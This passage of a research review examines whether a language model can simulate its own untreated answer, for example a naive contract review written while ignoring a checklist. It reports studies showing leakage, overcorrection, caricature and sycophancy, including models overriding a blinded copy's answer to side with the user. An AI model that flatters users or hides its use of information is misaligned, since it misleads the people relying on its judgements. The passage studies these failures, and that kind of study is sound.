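Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, tested 15 models on three forecasting tasks and checked the results in separate sessions. They give 50% as the score for guessing on each task.

In the first task, a model listed five words it associated with a target word. In another session, it had to identify which of several words had been on its list. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 63% of the time, but always answering "no" would have scored above 50%, because most of the words offered weren't on the lists.

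In the second task, each model predicted whether it would answer or refuse each of about 1,000 questions, some of them dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 32% right. Nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting a refusal and then answering. This matches the flattering bias, since it makes the untreated model look more cautious than it is.

In the third task, models ranked four questions at a time by how hard each would be for them. Larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and smaller ones about 60%. Models that reason before answering ranked the questions no better than models that don't, even though they answered more of them correctly.

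Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, obtained more encouraging results from four tasks, again without written reasoning or fine-tuning:

- **Predicting a word.** The model names the word that will appear at a given position in its answer. Scores ranged from 38% to 60%.
- **Predicting a decision.** The model forecasts how it will resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step.
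- **Identifying the prompt.** The model sees one of its own texts and picks the prompt that led to it from several paraphrases. Scores ranged from 36% to 61%.
- **Giving clues.** The model writes clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess it. Every model scored above 90%, so this task hardly separates them.

Overall, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, a difference that would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.021). This study and *Strangers to Themselves* mostly measure different things, although their results seem to conflict. Naphade and colleagues asked about single answers, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many situations. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to predict properties of single answers, its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its self-reports about rates barely improved, from 0.18 to 0.19.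 The agency wants a single answer for each contract, so the more encouraging results, those on single answers, are more relevant to it.

The dilemma task comes closest to the agency's case, because a model in one condition predicts what it would do in another. Naphade and colleagues compared three sets of probabilities for the two options: *p* after reasoning, *p*′ when the model forecast its reasoned decision, and *p*\* when it answered immediately. They measured how far *p*′ and *p*\* were from *p* using the Kullback–Leibler divergences KL(*p* ‖ *p*′) and KL(*p* ‖ *p*\*). For GPT-5.2, the forecast was much closer to the reasoned decision than the immediate answer was.

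This may not have required self-knowledge. Asking Qwen3-32B for a forecast spread its attention more widely over the text, and Naphade and colleagues suggest that this made it analyze the dilemma more carefully. The agency also needs a prediction in the other direction, since its model already has the help and must work out what it would do without that help.

### Writing an answer instead of forecasting it

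The main objection to applying this to self-simulated baselines is that the agency's model writes a review instead of forecasting one, and writing may use the same process that produces its ordinary reviews. Similarly, many people type the letter C with their usual finger but can't say which finger it is.

Several of the results support this objection. Song and colleagues found that what a model says about sentences agrees poorly with the probabilities it uses to produce them, so a model that describes a process badly may still be able to carry it out. The models in Binder's study failed to predict long answers, perhaps because a model can't simulate a whole film review before producing its first word, which it doesn't need to do when it writes the review out.

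Blandfort and Pawar also showed a model the exact knowledge questions and asked it to forecast how a different, named model would do. The forecasts fitted the forecasting model's own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Reading the questions seems to have triggered the forecasting model's usual process for answering them.

But the same process can give a different result in a different context. Binder and colleagues avoided asking models for their complete answers because they considered the task trivial, since a model could ignore everything before the embedded prompt and answer it. The agency's model could do the same if it could ignore the checklist, but a model may not be able to answer as if it didn't know something in its context.

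If the model can't ignore the checklist, it has to correct for it. Suppose the checklist has ten points and the model finds that the contract fails on six of them. To write a faithful naive review, it must predict which of the six it would have missed without the checklist, so the evidence on forecasting applies directly.

In a similar test, Ezra and colleagues asked models to write a question that they would get wrong. One small Llama model wrote "What is the capital of France?" and said it might answer Berlin. It answered correctly when asked, and nearly all the other models also chose questions they could answer. A model that misjudges its weaknesses this badly could easily put the wrong mistakes into a naive review.

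The rest of the evidence on writing is indirect. Chen's models chose from a list, and Binder's named properties of answers. The models in Naphade and colleagues' clue-giving task wrote text, but they weren't imitating an untreated answer. Blandfort and Pawar had models respond to new scenarios based on descriptions of the original tests, and the rates correlated with the original ones at only 0.14. The models produced those responses through the ordinary process, so that process doesn't guarantee a match when the input changes. However, a new scenario is a bigger change than adding a checklist to the same contract.

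Blandfort and Pawar propose, but haven't run, a more direct test in which a model first writes its answer to an item and then turns that answer into a prediction. This would show whether writing the answer first improves self-prediction, but a test of a self-simulated baseline would also need the treatment to be in the model's context while it writes.

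## Whether a model can disregard what its prompt has told it

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) put a person's race and gender into a prompt, asked a model to answer as if it didn't know either, and compared the result with the same model's answer to a prompt that left them out. The answers were a single word, so the task is quite different from writing a contract review. But the comparison measures fidelity directly, because each simulated answer has a matching answer from an independent run.

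The experiment used 65 scenarios in which someone must make a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or give a promotion. "Yes" is always the better outcome for the person. Combining each scenario with two genders and four races gave 520 prompts. Another 65 *blinded* prompts left out race and gender and called the person "they". Christian and Mazor took the scenarios from an older dataset in which other wording also varied with race and gender. For example, it called some 60-year-old military recruits "young" and others "old" or "elderly". The new versions of each scenario come from a single template, so they differ only in race, gender and the grammar that goes with them.

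Before a model writes its next word, it gives every candidate word a score called a *logit*. Christian and Mazor measured each answer as

*r* = logit(yes) − logit(no) = ln [*p*(yes) / *p*(no)]

A value of 0 means that "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and each extra unit multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. The distance between a simulated answer and a blinded one is the absolute difference between their values of *r*. The average distances for the two models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, were:

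| Prompt that included race and gender | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Do not discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Ignore" race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Redaction within the conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every attempt to make the models disregard the information moved their answers further from those they gave without seeing it. The answers moved furthest when the models were asked for the decision they would have made if they hadn't known, which is the request most like the letting agency's.

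In the redaction condition, the user first asked the model to rewrite the scenario without race or gender, and the researchers filled in a correct rewrite as the model's reply. The user then told the model to imagine that it had never seen the original and to judge only the redacted text. The answers were still far from the blinded ones, even though the context contained a clean copy of the task. Similarly, pasting the contract a second time, below the checklist, might not help the agency much.

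The same instructions partly reduced the average differences in how the models treated demographic groups, and after the redaction no significant effect of race or gender remained. Individual answers nevertheless moved further from the blinded ones.

### Leakage and overcorrection

A simulated baseline can miss the true one in either direction. Leakage makes it too much like the treated answer. *Overcorrection* pushes it past the true untreated answer, so that a model trying to leave out the checklist's help also leaves out things it would have found unaided. With *B* and *T* again standing for the average untreated and treated scores, the simulated score can be written as

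*B̂* = *B* + λ(*T* − *B*)

where λ is the share of the treatment's effect that remains in the baseline. If the treated score is the same in both designs, the measured gain is

*T* − *B̂* = (1 − λ)(*T* − *B*)

A perfect simulation has λ = 0. If half of the effect leaks into the simulated baseline, λ is 0.5 and the measured gain is half the true one. If the model overcorrects, λ is negative and the measured gain is too large. In the agency's invented example, the true scores are 62 and 70, so the true gain is 8. A simulated baseline of 66 reduces the measured gain to 4, and one of 58 increases it to 12.

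Leakage alone can't explain the distances for race and gender. If each of Qwen's simulated answers had fallen between its blinded answer and its ordinary informed answer, the average distance from the blinded answers would have been at most 1.34, but it was 5.46. Overcorrection doesn't explain Qwen's average shift either. Adding race and gender made Qwen more likely to say "yes", and asking it to answer as if it didn't know them made "yes" even more likely, which moved its answers further from the blinded ones on average.

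The wording of the request may be responsible. The blinded prompts omitted both the personal details and the instruction to disregard them, so the distances combine the effects of both. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that such an instruction can change an answer by itself. GPT-4.1 graded a summary out of 5, sometimes with a warning to disregard any earlier scores. The warning raised the average grade from 4.25 to 4.50 even when the prompt contained no earlier score.

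For the agency, both effects are part of the baseline error, because its prompt contains a checklist and a request to write without it.

Christian and Mazor's second experiment separates leakage from overcorrection more clearly. It tested *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to side with their users. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about washing up, and gave the model both parties' accounts each time. They varied only the order of the accounts and which one was labelled "my side" and which "their side". A model that disregarded the labels would support a given party equally strongly under either label, so the difference in support would be 0.

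Qwen's support for a party rose by 16.1 logits on average when that party was the user, and GPT-4.1's rose by 9.3. Qwen's difference stayed above 11 under every instruction to disregard the user's identity or not be sycophantic, so more than two-thirds of the effect remained. GPT-4.1 still favoured the user by 2.5 to 6.6 logits under most instructions (λ of about 0.3 to 0.7 on the scale above), but it favoured the *other* party by 5.9 logits (λ of about −0.6) when the user asked it not to be sycophantic.

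The same reversal occurred in one scenario in the first experiment. GPT-4.1 slightly favoured men for a scholarship, by 0.67 logits. When asked to decide as if it didn't know the applicant's race and gender, it favoured women by 1.95 logits.

### Whether the decisions change

A large logit distance may not change the decision. Suppose a model's blinded answer has *r* = 2, which means an 88% chance of "yes". If *r* rises by 3.85, GPT-4.1's average distance without any instruction, the chance becomes 99.7%. The model is more confident, but someone reading its answers would hardly notice. If the blinded answer has *r* = −2, the same rise takes the chance of "yes" from 12% to 86%, and the decision usually flips.

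Christian and Mazor report that the request to answer as if race and gender were unknown made "yes" much more likely, particularly in scenarios where the blinded answer would have been "no", so at least some decisions probably changed, though they don't count how many. But an average distance of 9.24, equivalent to multiplying or dividing the odds by about 10,000, must include many answers that were already close to certain. GPT-4.1 sometimes gave "yes" or "no" so little probability that it was missing from the 20 most likely words, the only ones for which OpenAI supplied probabilities. In those cases, Christian and Mazor used the probability of the twentieth word as an upper limit for the missing one.

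The same question arises for a contract review, in which the model makes many small decisions about whether to mention a clause. A grader sees only which clauses the model mentioned, so the score barely changes if the checklist makes the model surer about a clause it would nearly always have found.

Kapetanovic and colleagues showed eight models an invented low score, presented as coming from an earlier evaluation of the text being graded, and measured how it affected their scores and decisions. A larger shift in scores did not always mean a larger change in decisions. Llama 3.2 3B's scores shifted the most relative to their usual spread, yet it accepted only 3 percentage points fewer texts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores shifted less by that measure, but it accepted 22 points fewer because more of its grades crossed the pass mark.

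The warning to disregard earlier evaluations also had different effects on different tasks. It did not reduce the shift in GPT-4.1's scores on the summary, where the average grade fell by 0.43 with an earlier score present and by 0.46 with the warning added. The warning protected accuracy when the model sorted business messages into three categories. Without it, a wrong label from an earlier evaluation cut accuracy from 76% to 68%. With it, accuracy was 74% whether or not the wrong label was present. Models also don't always follow what a prompt supplies. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which models acting as judges often ignored a reference answer that was wrong.

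GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and Qwen2.5-7B is a 2024 model small enough to run on a single graphics card. Their large distances are evidence that simulated ignorance can fail badly, but they can't be used to estimate how badly a current model would do.

### Consulting a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor also gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model. The copy sees only that prompt, so if the prompt omits race and gender, the copy doesn't have to simulate ignorance of them. The models rarely used the tool when they weren't told to disregard anything. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used it 24% of the time and Qwen 30%. When asked to decide as if they didn't know race and gender, GPT-4.1 used it 35% of the time and Qwen 8%.

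The prompts the models wrote for their copies were not always blind. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright in these conditions, but between 18% and 33% of its calls contained a gendered pronoun. For Qwen the figures were 65% and 78%. Some calls left out the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation. An agent that writes its own prompt for an untreated subagent could make the same mistakes, so someone should read that prompt before trusting the baseline.

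To find out what models do with a properly blinded answer, the researchers wrote the redacted prompts themselves and showed each model the "yes" or "no" its copy gave. Both models mostly adopted that answer. Under all three debiasing instructions, their answers were closer to the blinded ones than with no instruction, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

The results on sycophancy were less complete. The blinded copies' prompts labelled the two parties with random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 followed its copy 79% of the time, but more often when the copy had sided with the user (83%) than when it hadn't (76%). Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The pattern shows that the models had access to an unbiased answer and overrode it, but it doesn't establish why.

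If the agency has a review from a copy that never saw the checklist, it can score that review directly. Passing the review back to the main model for a final "naive" version would only let the model change it.

### Knowledge that a persona should not have

Newer studies examine whether a model can suppress what it learned in training. The agency's problem is different because the untreated model is supposed to use its training and disregard only the checklist. But both problems require a model to produce an answer that doesn't depend on information it has.

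In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models play survey respondents, or *personas*, which companies use for market research. The prompt told each persona that it had never heard of a certain product, ingredient or organisation, and the persona then rated that item from 1 to 7. For every real item, the researchers invented one with a similar name, such as "psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, a dietary fibre. A persona that had really heard of neither should rate them about the same.

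The real items with a good reputation scored 0.32 points higher than their twins on average, and the difference was positive for all five models, ranging from 0.19 to 0.41. Of the 88 favourable items, 72 scored higher than their twins, so a few famous names don't explain the difference. In a separate test of two of the models, the researchers asked personas whether they knew 24 of the real items. In 96 questions per model, the personas never claimed to know any of them. Asking the agency's chatbot whether it used the checklist in its naive review would therefore be a poor check.

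Real items with a bad reputation differed from their twins by an average of only 0.08 points, because leakage had opposite effects that largely cancelled out. Household chemicals and food additives, where the question was closely related to the known hazard, scored 0.36 points lower than their twins. Companies and civic organisations scored 0.44 points higher, perhaps because a disreputable company is still more familiar than one that doesn't exist.

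These effects are small. When the models played experts who could use their knowledge, they rated favourable items at least 2.8 points above unfavourable ones. Some of the 0.32 may also come from the names, because a made-up word can look less trustworthy than a real one even to someone who knows neither. Lee and colleagues compared real items with invented ones, whereas Christian and Mazor compared each answer with one the same model gave when it really didn't have the information.

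Forecasting questions let researchers compare simulated ignorance with real ignorance. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), nine models including GPT-5.1 gave probabilities for events from a forecasting site. Some events had been resolved before the models' training data ended, and the prompt told the models to use only what was known before 2023. Others came after the training data, so the models really didn't know the outcome. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in accuracy between the two sets, and the remaining 52% corresponds to λ = 0.52. A leak of that size would reduce the agency's true gain of 8 to about 4. Human forecasters did almost equally well on both sets, so a difference in difficulty doesn't explain the gap.

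Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the written explanations did not mention anything after the cutoff, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others. Similarly, a naive review could have benefited from the checklist without mentioning it. *HindsightBench* (2026), a test for this problem in dated decisions, cites evidence that the risk-adjusted returns of AI trading agents halved when the trading period went past their training data.

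Suppressing knowledge seems hardest when the question doesn't ask about it directly. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) introduced tests of this, including multiple-choice questions that depend on an event after the cutoff but don't name it. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that GPT-4o, now an old model, gave the answer appropriate to the cutoff on 51% of these questions. Telling the model to think step by step lowered the share to 25%, possibly because the reasoning brought up the later event. Having the model first restate the cutoff in a short sentence raised the share to 65%. The agency's checklist is like the unnamed event, because nobody asks the model about it, but it can still affect which clauses the model looks at.

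### Secrets in the prompt

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether a model can disregard information in its prompt, which is where the agency's checklist appears. In one scene, a game character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics discussing in Spanish where to find a hidden mirror. A companion asks what they said. The model playing the character can read Spanish, but the character shouldn't be able to answer.

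Each of the 480 scenes has a twin with a different hidden fact, to correct for lucky guesses. Zhang's measure, *net use*, is the share of replies that use the scene's own fact minus the share that use the twin's. Across 11 open-weight models, net use was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. When asked in a separate call, most of these models could correctly say what the character could perceive. For foreign speech, net use was 68 points even in the scenes where the models had answered that question correctly.

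Most proprietary models did far better. In the main tests, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 had a net use of 1 point or less, Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9. They still passed on information that the character was allowed to have in about 99% of replies, so they weren't just withholding everything. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose net use reached 36 points. In one condition, more reasoning reduced its net use from 26 points to 3.

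This is the best evidence that a current model can keep part of its prompt out of an answer, but the result depends on how the prompt is written and laid out. When Zhang changed the system prompt, the character description, the layout of the scene and the question together, net use rose from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1. Changing only the layout raised net use from 0 to 62 points for Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model. An agency that found its simulated baselines faithful with one prompt would have to check them again after rewriting the prompt.

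Keeping a secret is also easier to define than writing an untreated answer. A character who heard only noise would almost never name the mirror's hiding place by chance, so the right response leaves it out. An untreated contract review, however, would probably mention several of the checklist's points anyway. A model that treats the checklist as a secret and avoids all ten points would have no leakage by Zhang's measure, but its naive review would be much too weak.

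Zhang stopped the leak by removing the hidden content from the model's input and describing only what the character could observe. For the 11 open-weight models, this lowered average net use across four kinds of hidden information from 61 points to zero, while the characters still reported what they were allowed to know. Deleting the whole event, which Zhang tried on four of the models, also stopped the leak. But the characters then mentioned the part they could observe in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% when the input described it.

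### Newer models can overcorrect

People who learn how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*, and Christian and Mazor note that it persists even when experimenters explicitly tell people to overcome it. In this report's terms, it is leakage, because knowing the outcome shifts the reconstructed judgement towards that outcome.

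Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash for the same bias and found a small effect in the opposite direction. The models read short everyday situations and estimated the likelihood of each of two outcomes. In separate calls, they read the same situation with one outcome revealed and were asked to ignore it and predict from the situation alone. They rated the revealed outcome as less likely than they did without knowing it. Gemini 3.8 Flash lowered its estimates by about 2 percentage points at a low reasoning setting and about 4 at a high one.

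The instruction to set the outcome aside seems to account for some of this. When Jhang kept the backward-looking question but removed the instruction, estimates rose by 3.9 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.9 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at the high setting.

Jhang had predicted hindsight bias, so the reversal was not a planned finding. The average shifts in Gemini's estimates are also below 5 points, which was set beforehand as the smallest effect of interest, and the situations come from a public dataset that the models may have seen in training. Even so, each simulated estimate can be compared with one from a call without the outcome, so this is the closest equivalent of Christian and Mazor's comparison for current models. The errors here are much less dramatic than GPT-4.1's, and they would make a treatment look slightly better than it is.

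## Whether models exaggerate the difference between two roles

A naive review can be too weak even if the model handles the checklist perfectly, because the word "naive" describes a role. When the letting agency asks for a naive review and an improved one, the model may write the first as a poor reviewer would and the second as an expert would, which would be contrast exaggeration.

The agency's prompt could cause this in two ways. The model may *overplay* the naive role, writing a worse review than it normally would just because someone asked for a naive one. There may also be a *pairing effect*, in which the model overplays the role more because the opposite role appears in the same context.

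Suppose the agency opens a fresh chat, pastes in only the contract and asks for a naive review, without mentioning a checklist or a second review. Call the average score of such reviews *N*. The baseline error then splits into two parts:

*B* − *B̂* = (*B* − *N*) + (*N* − *B̂*)

*B* − *N* measures overplaying, and *N* − *B̂* measures the pairing effect combined with any leakage from the checklist, which would have the opposite effect. In the earlier invented example, the real untreated reviews passed on 62 contracts and the weak simulated ones on 45. If *N* is 50, overplaying accounts for 12 of the 17 points and the shared context for the other 5. The agency could remove the 5 points by asking for the naive review in its own chat, but would also have to drop the word "naive" to remove the 12.

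A model could overplay the improved review too, but it has less room to do so, because its ability limits how well it can write but not how badly.

### Simulated students

Much of the research on models playing a less capable role comes from education, where developers want to try out tutoring software before real pupils use it. Researchers usually tell a model to answer as a student. This can show whether the model overplays the student, but not whether writing an expert's answer alongside exaggerates the difference, because the model writes only the student's answer.

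Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *HACHIMI-II*, compared role-played students with the records of real ones on three tests. They used Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. With the simplest prompt, the model had to respond as a student and saw only the question. The average shares of correct answers were:

| Test | Real students | Role-played students |
|---|---|---|
| Third-grade mathematics, in Chinese | 83% | 50% |
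| Multiple-choice mathematics | 57% | 59% |
| Science section of Brazil's school-leaving exam | 39% | 83% |

The simulated students made too many mistakes on the easiest test and far too few on the hardest. On the middle test, the average was nearly right, but the simulated student and the real one were both right or both wrong on only 50% of the questions.

Jiang and colleagues blame *competence leakage*, in which the model's own knowledge fills in for what the student doesn't know. That explains the Brazilian exam well, but not the third-grade test, where the model got half the problems wrong and real children missed about one in six. A model of this size could presumably solve nearly all of them, so the low score looks like an exaggeration of how badly children do.

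The model also made students too similar to each other. Another version of the prompt gave it each student's history and a profile based on that history. On the Brazilian exam, the strongest third of real students scored 61% and the weakest third scored 22%, but the simulated groups scored 82% and 78%. On the third-grade test, the real groups scored 93% and 74%, while the simulated groups both scored 49%. So a model can exaggerate the gap between a student and an expert while nearly erasing the gap between a strong student and a weak one. If the agency asked for reviews by a "weak" and a "strong" reviewer in separate chats, the two reviews might be very similar.

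A faithful simulation of a student has to make the same errors as the student, not just the same number of them. Jiang and colleagues tested this on real tutoring conversations by having the model write the student's next message. In one conversation, a student asked to multiply out 3(*n* − 4) wrote 3*n* − 4. The model wrote the correct answer, 3*n* − 12, under all four role-playing methods. Across the two sets of conversations, the role-played students made no error in 82% to 93% of the places where the real student had made one. They reproduced the real error, with the same kind of knowledge, step and cause, at most 17% of the time. Another model, GPT-5.4, classified the errors. It agreed with human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other, although the humans often disagreed about an error's cause.

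In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and Mohammadi (2026) had experts annotate real and generated programming errors without knowing which were which. From a sample of 401, they concluded that the generated errors were functionally indistinguishable from students' own. On problems that students struggle with more, the generated errors were more varied but less like students' errors.

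This doesn't contradict the results on tutoring, because an error can be typical of students without being the one that a particular student makes. The agency needs the naive review to miss the same clauses that the untreated model would miss. A lawyer might find every omission in the review plausible even if the untreated model would have caught those clauses and missed others. No one could detect this mismatch by reading the review.

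Novices also reason differently from a model that imitates them. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compares what learners said as they worked on problems to what models wrote when prompted to reason as novices. The models' reasoning was more coherent, wordier and more directed towards a solution. Adding context to the prompt made it more coherent and wordier still, apparently by leading the models to resolve points that a real novice leaves unresolved. The agency's prompt supplies a lot of context, including a full checklist, so it might have the same effect, which would make the naive review too good.

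### Predicting a student instead of playing one

Jiang and colleagues got much better results when they stopped asking the model to play the student. In their method, the model reads the student's past answers and describes the student in the third person. For each new question, it then predicts what the student knows, whether the student will make an error, and at which step. Fixed rules turn the prediction into limits on the answer, such as "one concrete error at this step", and the model writes an answer within those limits.

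The simulated averages on the three tests were then 83%, 59% and 38%, all within 2 percentage points of the real ones. The model reproduced 32% of the real errors in one set of tutoring conversations and 57% in the other. Most of the improvement came from predicting the student's state for each question. Without that step, the average on the Brazilian exam rose back to 80%, even though the model still had the student's history and profile.

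They argue that playing a weak student requires a model to suppress what it knows, while predicting what one would do lets it use that knowledge. For example, knowing the correct way to average two speeds helps a model foresee that a child will do it incorrectly. The agency could likewise ask the model which of the checklist's ten points an untreated reviewer would miss before asking it for the review.

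But the predictions relied on a record of the student's earlier answers, 30 of them in one example from the third-grade test. The agency would need a similar set of reviews that the model wrote without the checklist, and to collect them it would have to run the independent baseline it was trying to avoid. The method also wrote too many errors in some conversations. It reproduced 57% of the real errors in these, but its published scores imply that only about a quarter of the errors it wrote matched a real one.

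### Caricature

Researchers noticed overplaying in simulated people before they measured it in simulated students. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed a way to measure *caricature* in language models' simulations of people. A caricature overstates what is typical of a group and leaves out the differences among its members. Jiang and colleagues see their uniform students as the same phenomenon applied to ability.

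A model can caricature people by making them too consistent. In the climate experiment covered earlier, Li measured the correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action. Among the real participants it was only 0.11, since many people who believe in climate change do little about it. In GPT-4o mini's simulated answers it was 0.39, although the model simulated the answers on belief and action separately. When a prompt led the model through a psychological theory linking values to behaviour, the correlation rose to 0.75.

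A model playing a naive reviewer might be too consistent and make the whole review shallow, because shallowness in one place fits with shallowness elsewhere. In a real untreated review, the reviewer might miss a clause about deposits but analyse the break clause expertly.

The training that turns a language model into an assistant may be partly responsible. A *base model* has learned only to continue text, most of it written by people. An *instruction-tuned* model has had further training to follow instructions and answer helpfully. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) compared seven models before and after this training. They gave each version the beginning of a conversation and had it write the user's next message. Base models assigned about the same probability to messages from real people as to their own. The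 instruction-tuned versions assigned much lower probability to the real messages than to their own, which suggests that they write in a narrower range than people do. Kang and colleagues also argue that instruction-tuned models are more sensitive to single words that could be read as instructions, and "naive" might be such a word.

The seven models are fairly small, and this comparison is weak evidence of how well an assistant can imitate itself. A simulated student is inaccurate if it sounds like a competent assistant, but the agency's untreated reviewer is a competent assistant, so some of the habits that spoil other simulations would make this one more accurate. However, the word "naive" could lead the model to simulate someone else, such as a junior clerk on their first day. If the agency asked for "the review you would normally write", it would be describing the right reviewer, though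 the model would still have to disregard the checklist.

### Inflated effects in simulated experiments

Caricature concerns the answers in one condition, but the agency wants the difference between two, as do researchers who use models to simulate experiments on people. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 US survey experiments. They had GPT-4 simulate how samples of Americans would respond, and compared the simulated treatment effects with the 476 real ones. The correlation was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters.

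GPT-4 predicted the sizes of the effects much less accurately. It systematically overestimated them, according to the published version of the study, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology, who wrote a commentary on the study, says the predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones.

The correlation would be perfect even if every prediction were exactly twice the real effect. Suppose the agency has two checklists with true gains of 8 and 4 points. A method that doubles every effect would predict 16 and 8, so the agency would choose the better checklist but expect twice the benefit. Some researchers therefore propose using simulations only to rank treatments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses this proposal and warns that the rankings are less precise than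 they look, and that only comparison with human data can establish by how much.

Later tests show that inflation depends on the model. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some saw an AI-generated credibility label with each headline. Three models then gave a rating in place of each person, based on the person's politics and other details.

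| Who rated the headlines | Effect of the labels (partial η²) | Gap between own side's headlines and the other side's (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.002 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.001 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.168 | about 0 |

Partial η² is the variation in ratings due to the labels, divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. Llama's value is more than 50 times the human value, but the other two models' values were slightly below the human one. Llama is also a very small model. Some of its high value could come from ratings that varied too little for other reasons, which would reduce the unexplained variation.

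The last column is closer to the agency's question because it measures a contrast that depends on the role. People rated headlines that favoured their own side half a point higher than headlines that favoured the other side. All three models understated this gap when they played the same people, and Llama showed no gap. Models therefore do not always exaggerate how partisan a role is.

Other recent experiments found errors in both directions. Li's three models missed the real treatment effects by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with just over 4 for simple regression models. These are absolute errors, so they don't show whether the models overestimated or underestimated the effects. Li examined the direction for three of the treatments, and GPT-4o mini tended to overestimate their effects on attitudes. But for one of them, which asks people to imagine their future selves, it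 underestimated the effect on behaviour. Telling the model that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes made this underestimate worse.

In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments. For people deciding alone, GPT-4o matched the human results in all three experiments on whether each treatment had an effect and in which direction. Without descriptions of the participants, however, it showed an effect in one experiment where people had shown none. For groups, the simulated effect had the right direction in five of six comparisons. Human groups of equals tended to assume that an event with more deaths was deliberate, but simulated groups of equals showed no significant tendency to do so.

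None of this inflation seems to come from a shared context. Hoq and Weninger used a separate prompt for each rating. Li added the text of a treatment only to the prompts for treated participants, and Zhu and colleagues gave each simulated participant one version of the scenario. Hewitt and colleagues simulated responses to each condition and then calculated the effects. Separating the conditions therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate effect when a model is imitating people.

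The agency's problem is different because the model really uses the checklist when it writes the treated reviews. It has to predict how much a checklist changes a reviewer's work only when it writes the naive review. If it shares GPT-4's tendency to predict large effects, it might make that review too weak, but the doubling in Hewitt's study is not an estimate of how weak.

### Writing both roles together

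A test of the pairing effect would have a model write the same role twice, once alone and once beside its opposite, and compare the results. The experiments with simulated students and survey respondents can't provide that comparison because they cover one role or condition at a time.

Research on simulated conversations comes closer. Zhou and colleagues (2024), cited by Jiang and colleagues, compared interactions in which one model scripted every character with interactions in which each character was a separate agent that had only its own information. The interactions looked more successful when one model scripted everyone. Zhou and colleagues measured success, not how different the characters were, so this isn't direct evidence about contrast. But Jiang and colleagues attribute the result to characters having knowledge they shouldn't have. In the agency's case, such leakage would make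 the two reviews more similar.

Research on people offers one reason to expect exaggeration. Conway and Ross (1984) found that people who had taken a study-skills course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had reported at the time. Someone who rated their skills at 6 out of 10 both before and after the course could still believe they had improved if they now remembered their earlier skills as a 4. This resembles a self-simulated baseline because people who have taken the course are reconstructing what they were like without it. But they are recalling something that happened, and they may want to believe the course was worth their time. A model has no earlier review of the contract to remember, so its naive review could be wrong for different reasons.

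A much larger set of experiments suggests the opposite. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports six political experiments on 13,163 American adults. Each experiment randomly assigned people to answer a question once or twice. In three experiments, those who answered twice gave an opinion before and after reading some information. In the other three, they answered two versions of a question, such as whether to spend more on "welfare" and whether to spend more on "assistance to the poor".

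The effects were smaller among people who answered both versions of a question than among those who answered only one in 16 of 18 comparisons (six experiments in each of three samples), by 20% on average (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). They should have been larger if seeing both conditions made people exaggerate the difference. In one sample, support for "assistance to the poor" was 0.20 higher than support for "welfare", on a scale from 0 to 1, among people who answered only one version of the question about poverty, and 0.16 higher among those who answered both.

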